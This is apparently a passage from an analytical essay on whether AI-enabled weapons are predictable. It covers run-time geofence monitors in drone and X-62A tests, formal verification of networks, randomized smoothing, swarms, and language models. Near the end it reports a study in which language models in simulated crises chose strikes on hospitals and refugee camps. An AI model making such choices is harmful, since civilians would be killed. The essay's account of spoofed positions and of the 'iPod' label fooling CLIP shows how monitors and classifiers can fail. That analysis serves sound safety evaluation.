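The left side is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a positive number that the designers choose. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, and at zero it may not shrink at all. With α = 0.2 per second, a margin of 200 metres may shrink by up to 40 metres per second and a margin of 50 metres by up to 10. If the condition always holds, the margin after *t* seconds is at least *h*(0)e^(−α*t*), where *h*(0) is the margin at the start. This lower limit shrinks toward zero but never reaches it, so the aircraft never crosses the boundary. The monitor lets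 through any command that satisfies the condition and typically replaces any other with the closest one that does.

The hard part is choosing *h*. For an aircraft that cannot stop, a better choice than its current distance to the boundary is the distance that would remain at the closest point if it began its backup turn now. Once the turn begins, the closest point stays fixed and this distance stops shrinking, so the aircraft always has at least one command that satisfies the condition. If *h* were the current distance, an aircraft flying straight at the boundary at 40 metres per second from ten metres away would have no such command.

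Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use this second kind of margin but do not switch abruptly. Their system, Guardrails, mixes two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × (pilot's or policy's command) + λ × (backup command)

The number λ is close to 0 when the margin is large and rises smoothly to 1 as the margin falls to zero. A human pilot therefore keeps some control near the boundary, which matters less in a weapon without a pilot.

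### How wide the buffer has to be

The allowances in the calculation come from ordinary flight mechanics. Suppose the loitering munition flies at *V* = 40 metres per second and its backup is a level turn at a bank angle φ of 45 degrees. The radius of the turn is:

*R* = *V*² / (*g* tan φ) = 1,600 / (9.81 × 1) ≈ 163 metres

An aircraft that heads straight for the boundary needs one radius of room before it flies parallel to it. If the monitor and the controls take one second to act, the aircraft covers another 40 metres. If its estimated position may be 30 metres off, it needs 30 more. The total is about 233 metres. Speed has a large effect, because the radius grows with its square:

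| Speed | Turning radius | One second of delay | Position error | Buffer | Left of a 10 km box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 41 m | 20 m | 30 m | 91 m | 96 km² |
| 40 m/s | 163 m | 40 m | 30 m | 233 m | 91 km² |
| 80 m/s | 652 m | 80 m | 30 m | 762 m | 72 km² |

The last column assumes that the designers apply the full buffer everywhere. A monitor that takes heading into account lets the aircraft fly closer to the edge when flying parallel to it. With the barrier condition above and α = 0.2, if an aircraft flew straight at the edge at 40 metres per second, the monitor would begin to change its course 433 metres from the edge, 200 metres before the buffer begins.

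These figures assume no wind. A wind of 10 metres per second towards the boundary carries the aircraft outward throughout the delay and the turn, and raises the buffer at 40 metres per second from 233 to about 310 metres. Designers therefore have to state a maximum wind as well as a maximum speed. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) applies the same geometry to a simulated aeroplane whose backup manoeuvre is to fly in circles. The centre of each circle has to be at least one turning radius plus a margin from the geofence.

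The attack needs a separate rule. A munition in a steep dive can soon no longer turn away, so the monitor has to check before the dive that the target lies inside the boundary by more than the position error and the likely miss distance.

### When the position is wrong

All of this depends on the estimated position. Let *d* be the weapon's true distance inside the boundary, in metres, and *d̂* the estimated distance. The monitor keeps *d̂* at 30 or more. If the error is at most 30 metres, then *d* ≥ *d̂* − 30 ≥ 0 and the weapon is inside. An error of up to *e* metres guarantees only that *d* ≥ 30 − *e*. With an error of two kilometres, the weapon could be 1,970 metres outside the boundary without the monitor registering a violation. The fuel depot in Latvia was 40 kilometres from the border, and no practical buffer would cover an error that large.

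The guarantee therefore holds only if the sensors' position error stays within 30 metres. A learned route policy does not make this condition harder to meet, but a learned position estimator might, because the 30-metre limit would then be a test result instead of a property of the equipment. If testers find that the error exceeds 30 metres in one image in a thousand over farmland in summer, the guarantee is only as reliable as that figure, and nobody knows what the figure would be over snow. A deep network can thus make navigation unpredictable even though the monitor contains no network.

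Designers can give the monitor its own position source. NASA's prototype used a network of small radio transmitters on the ground, independent of GPS. An army would struggle to set up such transmitters around an enemy battery, so a weapon would have to compare several onboard sources, such as satellite signals, inertial sensors and terrain matching, and treat a large disagreement between them as a fault.

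The monitor can also keep widening the buffer while it has no trustworthy position. With the inertial sensors described earlier, the allowance for error would grow to 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes without a fix, shrinking the search area from 91 to about 36 square kilometres. The monitor can end the mission before no search area is left. A small civilian drone can cut its motors or open a parachute, but a munition's designers must also ensure that the warhead does not explode on landing. A commander who knows these rules cannot predict whether someone will jam the weapon, but she can predict how the mission will end if they do.

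### NASA's Safeguard

*SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes an independent geofence that NASA's Langley Research Center built for small drones. Commercial drones often already have a geofence, but it usually runs on the same processor as the autopilot and relies on the same satellite signal, so one fault can disable both. Safeguard is a separate box with its own position sources.

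Safeguard uses three boundaries. The drone must never cross the outermost, called the hard boundary. The terminate boundary lies inside it, at the greatest distance the drone could travel after its motors stop, and the warning boundary lies further inside. Both inner boundaries move further from the hard boundary as the drone's speed increases. When the drone reaches the warning boundary, Safeguard signals the autopilot to turn back. If the drone still reaches the terminate boundary, Safeguard signals a separate mechanism that cuts the power, opens a parachute or forces a landing.

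The software uses two methods to check whether the drone is inside the designated area. One draws a line outward from the drone and counts how many times it crosses the boundary; an odd number means the drone is inside. The other counts how many times the boundary winds around the drone. The engineers proved properties of the software with a formal verification tool, and in the process they found awkward boundary shapes that could have caused problems. Such a proof is feasible because the program is small.

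In one series of flights, an eight-rotor drone repeatedly crossed the edge of a rectangle above the NASA campus. The engineers had not connected Safeguard to the controls, because they wanted to observe its signals, and they found no false alarms and no missed crossings. In another test, the flight plan took the drone at 8 metres per second along a street and into a forbidden zone above a junction. Safeguard's warnings made the drone back away three times. The engineers then simulated a broken autopilot that did not respond to the warnings, and Safeguard forced a landing before the drone reached the zone.

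The last test matters most for a learned policy, since a policy that ignores every warning is about as bad as a policy can be. But the tests were small. Young and colleagues used only one multi-rotor drone, do not give the number of flights, and list wind as an unsolved problem. Flying close to buildings weakened the GPS signal, but nobody tried to falsify it. NASA has continued with this approach, and Ancel (2024) describes later flights with drones meant for cities, in which the safety functions again ran independently of the autopilot.

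### The X-62A

A fast aeroplane is harder to keep inside a boundary than a rotor drone, because it cannot stop in the air. Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62A over California in September 2024, in five flights with 14 test points. The geofence was a straight line, and the backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. A human pilot flew straight at the line. As the aircraft approached, Guardrails gradually took over and banked it until it flew parallel to the line. The pilot then tried aggressively for about 25 seconds to roll the aircraft across, and Guardrails cancelled most of each command. In a later test, the pilot spent ten minutes repeatedly trying to break the geofence, a minimum altitude and a g-force limit. The aircraft never crossed the geofence or the altitude limit.

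The aircraft exceeded the g-force limit by fractions of a g, although the paper reports complete success. Guardrails had limited the command, but the aircraft overshot it because the real controls behave in a more complicated way than the simple model in the program. The model also treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. The mathematical guarantee applies only to the model, so the allowances have to cover the difference between the model and the aircraft.

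The 14 successes are also weak statistical evidence. Even if the test points were independent and equally hard, the results would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19 per cent, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. Most of the confidence has to come from the mathematics and the separate measurements of speed, delay and position error. Singletary also runs a company that sells safety systems of this kind.

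In these flights, Guardrails supervised a human pilot rather than the X-62A's learned policies. The flights are still useful evidence about learned policies, because the monitor does the same calculation whoever issues the commands, and a test pilot ordered to break the limits may well be harder to keep within them than a policy with no such aim. However, a policy could issue commands in faster or stranger sequences than a person would.

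While a learned policy flies the X-62A, "safety trips" that engineers first proved in the late 1990s monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. The AFRL official said that this lets the team update a policy and fly it again within hours without airworthiness problems. The evidence that a boundary monitor works still holds after the policy changes, because it never depended on the old policy. When a select function is retrained, however, its testers strictly speaking have to start counting errors again.

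### Newer work with learned policies

In April 2026 the Air Force flew two further test programmes on the X-62A. In one, a learned policy used live infrared data to steer the aircraft towards another aircraft, and made 27 intercepts in eight flights (DefenseScoop, *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts*, 2026). In the other, an outside company's policy flew with new safety rules meant to keep it within limits set by the user. Such rules are close to what a commander would want, but neither the DefenseScoop article nor the Air Force's own account, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, reports how often the rules intervened or whether the aircraft ever broke a limit. In July, DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced that an AI policy was flying a converted F-16 from the ordinary fleet, with a person supervising.

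*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) tested a geofence on a small drone that takes commands from a language model. During a real flight, a script sent a command to fly to a point 30 metres outside the fence. The server that relays commands rejected it, and the drone held its position and then landed normally. This was a single trial with a scripted command, but it shows that a geofence depends little on what produces the commands.

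*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compares two kinds of monitor for learned policies that keep small drones apart when satellite navigation is poor. Both use the same worst-case estimate of where the aircraft might be. The first uses a barrier condition to override the policy's commands, and it brought no measurable improvement in safety. The second feeds the estimate to the policy and lets the policy respond, and it cut near-collisions by 90 per cent. According to the paper, the first monitor did not help because its barrier condition covered only the next step and cut short avoidance manoeuvres that take several steps.

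This result doesn't refute the case for a boundary monitor, because a boundary doesn't move or react as other aircraft do, and a monitor that calculates a complete backup turn looks much further ahead than one step. It does show that a barrier condition is of little use if designers choose the margin badly. Feeding the policy more cautious data worked better on average, but the outcome then depends on how a trained network responds to that data, so users have a measured rate instead of a guarantee. A designer could use both cautious data for the policy and an independent monitor at the boundary.

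Almost all of this evidence comes from settings without enemy interference. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety analysis for a planned flight of a neural-network controller with a geofence, assumed daylight, rehearsed scenarios and no adversary. Neither the Safeguard tests nor the Guardrails tests included deliberate jamming or spoofing. The tests are good evidence that a monitor can keep an aircraft inside a boundary when its position estimate is roughly right, but it is unclear how often a weapon's estimate would be that accurate in a war. The same uncertainty applies to a weapon with hand-written waypoints. Without a monitor that has its own source of position data, a false satellite signal would lead it out of the area just as easily.

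## What can be proved about a trained network

A boundary monitor keeps an aircraft inside its permitted airspace without any proof about the network that steers it, but engineers can also prove some properties of the network itself. In formal verification, they specify a set of inputs, X, and a set of acceptable outputs, Y, and a program tries to prove that every input in X gives an output in Y. The program may find a proof, find a counterexample (an input in X whose output lies outside Y), or run out of time.

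A proof is stronger evidence than a test record because it covers every input in X, including untested ones, regardless of how often each occurs in use. Three thousand trials without an error only put an upper limit on the error rate, and only for similar conditions. A proof is also an exception to the rule that people can learn what an opaque network does only by running it, because the verification program works directly from the weights and no person has to understand them.

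### A proof about two neurons

Suppose a tiny steering network takes one sensor reading, *x*, between −1 and 1, and outputs a turn rate, *y*, in degrees per second. It has two units, or neurons, *a* and *b*:

*a* = max(0, *x* + 1)

*b* = max(0, *x*)

*y* = *a* − *b*

The designers want to be sure that the turn rate never exceeds 2 degrees per second. They can't test every reading because there are infinitely many. Interval arithmetic covers them all at once by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. Since *x* lies between −1 and 1, *a* lies between 0 and 2, and *b* lies between 0 and 1. So *y* can be no larger than the largest *a* minus the smallest *b*, which is 2 − 0 = 2, and no smaller than the smallest *a* minus the largest *b*, which is 0 − 1 = −1. This proves that the turn rate never exceeds 2 degrees per second.

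The true range is much narrower. For negative readings *b* is zero, so *y* equals *x* + 1 and lies between 0 and 1. For positive readings *y* is (*x* + 1) − *x*, which is always 1. For *y* to reach 2, *a* would have to be 2, which requires *x* to be 1, and *b* would have to be 0, which requires *x* to be zero or less. Interval arithmetic ignores that both units depend on the same reading, so it cannot prove that the turn rate stays at or below 1.5, although this is true.

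One remedy is to cut the input range into pieces and repeat the calculation for each:

| Reading *x* | *a* | *b* | *y* = *a* − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

*y* cannot exceed 1.5 in any piece, so the property holds. Another remedy is to keep *x* in the calculation. Because max(0, *x*) is never less than *x*, *y* is never more than (*x* + 1) − *x* = 1. This gives the exact upper limit in one step.

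In a deep network, each layer starts with ranges that the previous layer has already made too wide. If every layer doubled the excess width, ten layers would multiply it by about a thousand, and the final range would be useless. Splitting the input ranges into smaller pieces helps only when there are few inputs. Five inputs split into ten pieces each give 100,000 combinations, which a computer can handle. A 200 by 200 pixel greyscale image has 40,000 inputs, and splitting each range just once, into two pieces, gives a number of combinations more than 12,000 digits long.

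### Aircraft that must not collide

The best-known early proofs concern ACAS Xu, a system that advises uncrewed aircraft how to avoid collisions. It originally looked up its advice in a table of about two gigabytes. In a prototype, engineers replaced the table with 45 networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network takes in five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. Each network has 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 weights, which is tiny compared with image-recognition networks.

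Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but this could not rule out a fault in an encounter they had not simulated. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote down ten properties and checked them with their own program. The program relies on each unit being either on, passing its total forward, or off, outputting zero. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula that standard methods can handle. With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, a 91-digit number, but the program fixed a unit's state only when it had to and could leave many unfixed.

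In certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead, the program proved that none of the 42 networks it checked ever advises "clear of conflict". For one network, it proved that the advice is always "strong right" when the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left. It also found a counterexample to another property, which confirmed a fault that engineers had already noticed in simulations and planned to fix by retraining. One proof about a single network took 50 hours, and five checks ran out of time.

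Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. No known method for solving NP-complete problems always stays fast as the problems grow. The result concerns the worst case, so it does not rule out quick proofs about particular networks, and programs have since become much faster at finding them.

### The tools in 2026

Researchers compare their verification programs in an annual competition, which had eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports the results of the latest round, which had 13 programs. Three of them settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The winning program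 proved one property in about two seconds per network, compared with an average of 2.7 hours in 2017, partly because of better hardware. The 2017 program ran out of time on another of the original properties, that one network never advises a strong turn when the aircraft are far apart in height. This property is false, and the 2026 winner found a counterexample in under half a second.

The winning program combines the two remedies from the small example, keeping track of how units depend on earlier ones and splitting the problem where the ranges are still too wide. In the main part of the competition it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems. These are some of its results:

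| Network | Weights | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice suits the encounter | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | Output stays near a simple formula | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Image transformer | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives small pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Label survives small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
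| Small pictures, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | Label survives small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | Label survives small pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The program proved every property of the largest network in the table but left many problems unsettled for the transformer, which has a more complicated design but less than a thousandth as many weights. The table does not show how often networks are stable in general, because researchers had removed easy problems from some of the sets. Proofs about the small pictures typically took 20 to 30 seconds.

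One set of problems, which used a simplified object detector, comes close to the select function. The task was to prove that at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the same object after any small change to the picture. The winner proved this for 66 of 72 pictures.

Problems that include a model of motion matter more for the navigate function. A proof that ACAS Xu gives certain advice does not show that aircraft following the advice will miss each other, because that also depends on how they fly. One set of 12 problems therefore combined the controller with a model of the thing it controls, and the task was to determine whether the system stays safe from every starting state within set limits. The winner proved safety in six of these problems and disproved it in the other six. The networks were small, with at most about 4,000 weights, and the proofs apply to real systems only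 to the extent that the models of motion are accurate. Designers of a weapon's steering policy could try for a similar proof, but a run-time monitor would usually be easier to build.

### The price of a provable network

A picture is "certified" if the network labels it correctly and a proof shows that no change within a stated limit alters the label. Networks trained in the ordinary way are often hard to certify, so researchers train some specially for certification. One such network, described by Ladner and colleagues, labelled 83.5 per cent of a standard set of small everyday pictures correctly. Researchers could certify 66.0 per cent of the pictures against shifts of up to 2 levels out of 255 in every pixel value. For a similar network trained to withstand shifts of up to 8 levels, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Ordinary networks label well over 90 per cent of these pictures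 correctly, so an army that insisted on this kind of proof might get a weapon that makes more mistakes.

Verification programs also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Most of these failures came from one program with a late bug, but the winner also had one. On the transformer problems, the program that came tenth overall reported proofs for all 200 pictures, while the winner reported proofs for 123. These problems are poorly suited to exposing false proofs because their creators had removed most of the pictures with known counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues want future programs to write out their proofs so that other software can check them.

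Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round their results, and different computers may round differently. When an output is extremely close to the limit, rounding can determine whether the property holds. Designers can reduce this risk by leaving a margin and verifying the network as it will run on the weapon's own computer.

Retraining changes the network's weights, which invalidates both earlier proofs and earlier counts of error-free trials. But engineers can rerun the verification program on the new weights, often within minutes, without collecting new trials.

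### A certificate from random noise

Randomized smoothing can certify networks of any size because it uses only the network's outputs. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed it as a defence with a proven guarantee, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a stronger guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The computer makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh random noise to every pixel of each copy, and runs the network on all of them. The label the network gives most often becomes the answer.

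The answer is stable because a slightly altered picture with noise added looks much like the original with noise added, so the votes cannot shift very far. Suppose the leading label wins at least a share *p*A of the votes, and every other label at most *p*B. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, no change to the picture smaller than *R* can alter the answer, where:

*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

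Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, 99 per cent of the curve lies below 2.326, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.326. With σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.99 and *p*B = 0.01, the radius is:

*R* = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

The proof is based on the worst network that could have produced these votes. With two labels, a change of size 0.5 can reduce the leading label's share from 99 per cent to 91 per cent at worst, and a change of size 1 can reduce it to 63 per cent. At 1.16 the share may fall to one half, where the guarantee ends. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the votes alone cannot justify a larger radius.

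The certificate is probabilistic because the computer can only estimate the vote shares from a sample. If all of 300 noisy copies get the label "launcher", the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that the label's share is at least 99 per cent. Unlike frames from a video, these trials are independent, because the computer draws new noise each time. But running the network 300 times for every picture would be a heavy load for the small computer in an expendable drone.

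Cohen and colleagues score each pixel from 0 for black to 1 for white. They measure the size of a change to a picture by squaring the change in each pixel, adding up the squares and taking the square root. A radius of 1.16 therefore covers any change to a single pixel, but not changing two pixels from black to white. Spread evenly over a grey picture of 200 by 200 pixels, a change of that size would shift each pixel by about 1.5 levels out of 255. A passing cloud that darkened every pixel by 10 levels would make a change of size 7.8, almost seven times the radius. A painted patch that lightened an area of 10 by 10 pixels by half the scale would make a change of size 5.

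The certificate covers faint alterations of the whole picture and strong alterations of a tiny part of it. It was designed for the almost invisible changes that can mislead networks, and it gives a guarantee against those. It does not cover most of the changes that occur in a war, such as different weather, a new viewing angle, mud or a tarpaulin over the launch tubes. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions of the method to sets of changes with other shapes, but someone still has to specify the set. More noise can give a larger radius, but it also hides details that the network needs. In the 2019 tests, on everyday photographs, the network with the best result at a radius of 1 labelled 57 per cent correctly and was certified for 37 per cent. For the best network at a radius of 3, the figures were 44 and 12 per cent.

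A certificate also does not show that the label is correct. If the network labels 99 per cent of the noisy copies of a lorry "launcher", the formula gives the same radius of 1.16, and the certificate guarantees that the weapon will keep mistaking the lorry for a launcher under any change to the image smaller than that radius.

### Writing the property down

Designers cannot prove that a weapon selects only the right targets, because nobody can specify which combinations of pixel values show a lawful military target.

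Researchers avoid this problem by starting with pictures that people have already labelled and proving that the network still gives the same label after small changes. These proofs cover a tiny fraction of the possible pictures. If each dot in the 200-by-200 picture may move up or down by up to two levels, the number of pictures covered by one proof has about 28,000 digits, while the number of possible pictures has more than 96,000. Proofs about a million starting pictures would add only six digits to the 28,000. Most possible pictures look like static and will never reach the weapon's camera, so the proofs don't need to cover them. But nobody has a list of the pictures that will reach it, and a new photograph of a lorry is unlikely to be within two levels of any labelled picture at every dot.

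The competition also included 100 problems about a moving camera. For 93 of them, the winner proved that the network's label for an indoor object stays the same while the camera moves or turns very slightly, in one example by a hundredth of a millimetre. A loitering munition flying at 40 metres per second covers that distance in a quarter of a microsecond.

A more promising method describes the scene instead of the pixels. For the taxiing aircraft in the table, researchers joined the steering network to a second network that generates camera pictures from four numbers. Two give the aircraft's position and heading, and two represent changes in the surroundings. The property could then refer to a range of positions and headings, which people can specify. A weapon's designers could similarly generate pictures of a launcher from every angle and distance and try to prove that the network recognises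 it in all of them. The proof would cover only pictures that the generator can produce, so an error in the generator would leave a gap. It would also address missed targets rather than false engagements, which are the greater danger. To rule out false engagements, the designers would need to generate pictures of everything that is not a launcher, including vehicles nobody has built yet. They could do this for a short list of objects, such as ambulances and school buses, and a proof about ambulances would be valuable.

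Even a perfect generator would not be enough to define "lawful". A launcher looks the same after it has been captured, so the property to be proved would have to include facts that are not in the picture.

People can also get a property wrong even when it involves only a few familiar quantities. One of the ten ACAS Xu properties was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The 2017 program found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks for which it reached an answer. The researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the fault was in the property.

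These proofs show that engineers can guarantee some properties of a deep network, including some that concern target selection. If a ship's gun used a small network whose only inputs were an object's speed, distance and direction of travel, engineers could probably prove that it never outputs "engage" for an object moving away from the ship. But a line of ordinary code could enforce the same rule without such a proof. Designers have the strongest reason to use deep learning when they can't write the rule themselves, as with telling launchers from lorries in a picture. For the same reason, they can't state the property they would most like to prove in those cases.

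## Learning during use, swarms and general-purpose models

The tests and proofs described so far concern a single network with frozen weights and one kind of input. They are weaker evidence about a weapon that keeps learning after activation, a swarm of weapons that respond to one another, or a weapon that relies on a general-purpose model like those behind chatbots. There is a stronger case that these systems are unpredictable, though deep learning is not always the reason.

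### Learning after activation

Suppose the loitering munition's network adjusts its weights once a minute during the forty-minute mission. The testers tried only the version that the commander launched, and by the end of the mission the weapon has run forty others. A lorry that scored 0.85 in the tenth minute, below the threshold of 0.9, might score 0.92 in the thirtieth. An error rate or a proof established for the original weights does not carry over to the new ones.

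New training can also undo old training. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network 17 sums involving 1, then 17 involving 2. After a few rounds of the new sums, it got most of the old ones wrong. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting. They have since found ways to reduce it, but a weapon that spent half an hour adjusting to mud and hedges might still get worse at recognising ambulances.

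Training needs labels, too, and after activation nobody is there to supply them. The weapon could use its own high-scoring classifications as labels. If it flew over a crane that scored 0.91 for "launcher", it would train on the crane as an example of a launcher, and the next crane would score higher. The weapon could not learn from the result of its attack either, because the attack destroys the weapon.

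If identical munitions kept learning during use, their networks would soon differ, because each would have flown over different ground. Testers could then no longer find out how one munition behaves by testing another. An enemy might also influence what the weapons learned. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its launch after users got it to post abuse.

These problems come from changing a program while it is in use, which engineers can do without a neural network. The X-15, an American rocket plane, had a control system that adjusted its own sensitivity in flight. On 15 November 1967 the pilot, Michael Adams, had just recovered from a spin when the control system began to oscillate. The oscillation kept the system from reducing its sensitivity, and the aircraft broke up, killing Adams. An electrical fault and Adams's disorientation had contributed to the spin, but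 the control system prevented him from recovering fully.

Freezing the weights removes the unpredictability caused by learning during use. Engineers can still retrain and retest the network between missions. Some frozen networks carry stored values from one picture to the next, so their output for a lorry depends partly on what the camera captured before it. Testers can handle this by replaying the whole sequence, which gives the same outputs each time.

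No fielded weapon is publicly known to change its weights after activation, although an army that had one might keep it secret. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 articles, nevertheless describes autonomous weapons in general as using "self-learning capabilities to adapt over time". The Phalanx and landmines do not do this. The ICRC more carefully describes learning after activation as something that machine learning can allow, and thinks that weapons that learn this way would probably be unlawful. States in the GGE are discussing a rule against real-time learning that changes a weapon's mission.

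### Swarms

In a swarm, each drone responds to what its neighbours do, so the group can behave in ways that nobody programmed into any single drone. Researchers call this emergent behaviour.

Tamás Vicsek and colleagues published a simulation of this in 1995. They placed 300 particles in a square and gave them all one rule. At each step, a particle takes the average direction of all particles within a distance of 1, adds a small random turn, and moves forward by 0.03. In a square 25 units wide, where a particle had only one or two others within range, the particles formed separate groups that moved in different directions. In a square 5 units wide, with nearly 40 others in range, all 300 ended up moving the same way. The rule was the same in both squares and did not specify a common direction. Someone who knew the results could predict that a crowded group would line up, but not which way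 it would go.

An invented example shows how this could affect target selection. Suppose that each drone in a swarm wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of non-military objects at a threshold of 0.95 and 1 per cent at 0.80, as in the earlier table. Launchers often stand near one another, so the programmers make all drones lower their threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 for one minute when any drone reports a launcher. Each new report restarts the minute.

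If each drone checks ten objects a minute, a single drone at the lower threshold makes a false report about once in ten minutes, so its threshold almost always goes back up. Ten drones make one false report a minute between them, and fifty make five. A chain of false reports ends only when a full minute passes without one. If the errors are independent and the swarm makes *n* false reports a minute, the average chain contains *e*ⁿ of them:

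| Drones | False reports per minute | Average length of a chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 5 | 148 |

Fifty drones that attacked whatever they reported would run out of munitions first. Anyone can read the rule that causes this, but tests on a single drone would have shown almost nothing unusual.

Testers can treat the whole swarm as one system and count its errors over complete missions. By the rule of three, they would need 3,000 missions without a false engagement to put an upper limit of 0.1 per cent on the rate of missions with one. For a swarm of fifty drones, that means 150,000 flights. In practice they would have to simulate most of these flights, and the result would hold only for swarms of about fifty drones.

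Some guarantees carry over from one drone to the group. If every drone has a working boundary monitor, the whole swarm stays inside its boundary whatever pattern it forms, as long as the designers prevent collisions between drones turning back. But if each of fifty drones may strike once, the swarm may strike fifty times, perhaps several times at the same building, so the designers need a separate strike limit for the group.

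Deep learning makes swarms harder to predict in other ways. Drones with the same network share its mistakes, so agreement among ten drones about a lorry is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent observers. Designers may also train a swarm's drones together without specifying how they should cooperate. In 2019 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated teams to play hide-and-seek. After many millions of games, the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes to get over the hiders' walls, which the researchers had not known their simulator allowed. But as with the six-legged robot, the unexpected behaviour emerged during training.

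The ICRC argues that users of a complex swarm could predict its performance only as a set of probabilities, based on the inputs they expect. That seems right, but the paper then draws a conclusion about weapons that use machine learning, although its argument about emergent behaviour would apply equally to a swarm with hand-written rules.

### General-purpose models

A large language model is a deep network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word, or part of a word. Many current models also accept pictures. An army might use one to draft plans, or to recognise targets from a written description instead of from a hundred thousand labelled photographs. One model can do many tasks, which makes it attractive but also hard to test, because no sample of inputs represents everything that people might ask of it.

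Language models often give different answers to the same question, even though their weights are frozen. Suppose a model's final totals are 2 for the word "strike" and 1 for the word "wait". The formula that turned the lorry's totals into scores gives "strike" 73 per cent and "wait" 27 per cent. Most chatbots then pick the next word at random, with these probabilities. In a plan with fourteen such steps, the model would pick the more likely word every time in only about 1 per cent of runs.

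Designers can switch this random draw off so that the model always takes the word with the highest score. Some variation may remain even then. In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave a model the same request 1,000 times with the random draw off and got 80 different answers. The server was processing requests in groups, and the size of the group affected how the computer rounded its sums. After they rewrote the arithmetic to prevent this, all 1,000 answers were identical. Engineers can therefore remove this kind of unpredictability by changing how they run the model.

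Sensitivity to wording is harder to remove. Melanie Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that changing only a prompt's layout, such as its spacing and punctuation, could shift one model's accuracy on a task by up to 76 percentage points. Models that connect pictures with words can also respond to writing in a scene. In 2021 OpenAI researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and their model CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with a score of 99.7 per cent. A user cannot easily tell which differences in wording will change a new model's output, even though newer models may handle these cases well.

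A designer could give the model one fixed instruction, switch off the random draw and allow only the outputs "engage" and "pass over". The model would then be an ordinary select function, and testers could measure its errors as they would for any other frozen network. But it would lose most of the flexibility that made a general-purpose model attractive.

### Ninety simulated crises

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested how language models choose targets when they have more freedom. In each simulation, six copies of one model played six unnamed countries in an air conflict lasting 14 turns. On each turn, every country could take three actions from a list of 30, which included strikes on five military targets, five targets with both military and civilian uses, and five civilian targets, such as a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall ran 30 simulations for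 each of three models:

| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with any civilian strike |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | about two-thirds |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about one-third |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | about one-sixth |

The averages don't show how unevenly the strikes were distributed across simulations. Gemini-2.5's rate amounts to 27 civilian strikes, all in five of its thirty simulations. If the strikes had occurred independently, about 18 of the thirty would have contained at least one. A single run would most likely have contained none, but about one in six contained several. The strikes probably clustered because each turn's events became part of the next turn's input, so one civilian strike made others more likely. Expected civilian deaths per non-military strike also rose during the simulations, from an average of 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones,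 on a rough scale that Drinkall built from past attacks.

The experiment also compared scenarios that were identical except for their location. Gemini-2.5 selected 1.82 times as many strikes on targets with both military and civilian uses when the text placed the crisis in the Middle East instead of the South China Sea. The location made no clear difference to the number of strikes on civilian targets.

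These results are a poor guide to how a military system would behave. Half the actions on the list were strikes, which Drinkall accepts may have encouraged aggression, and the study changed little in the prompts except the location. It had no human players for comparison, and all three models are now far behind the best available. Choosing from a written list is also a different task from recognising a launcher in a picture. Still, the experiment shows that a model with frozen weights can behave very differently from one run to the next when its earlier outputs affect its later inputs.

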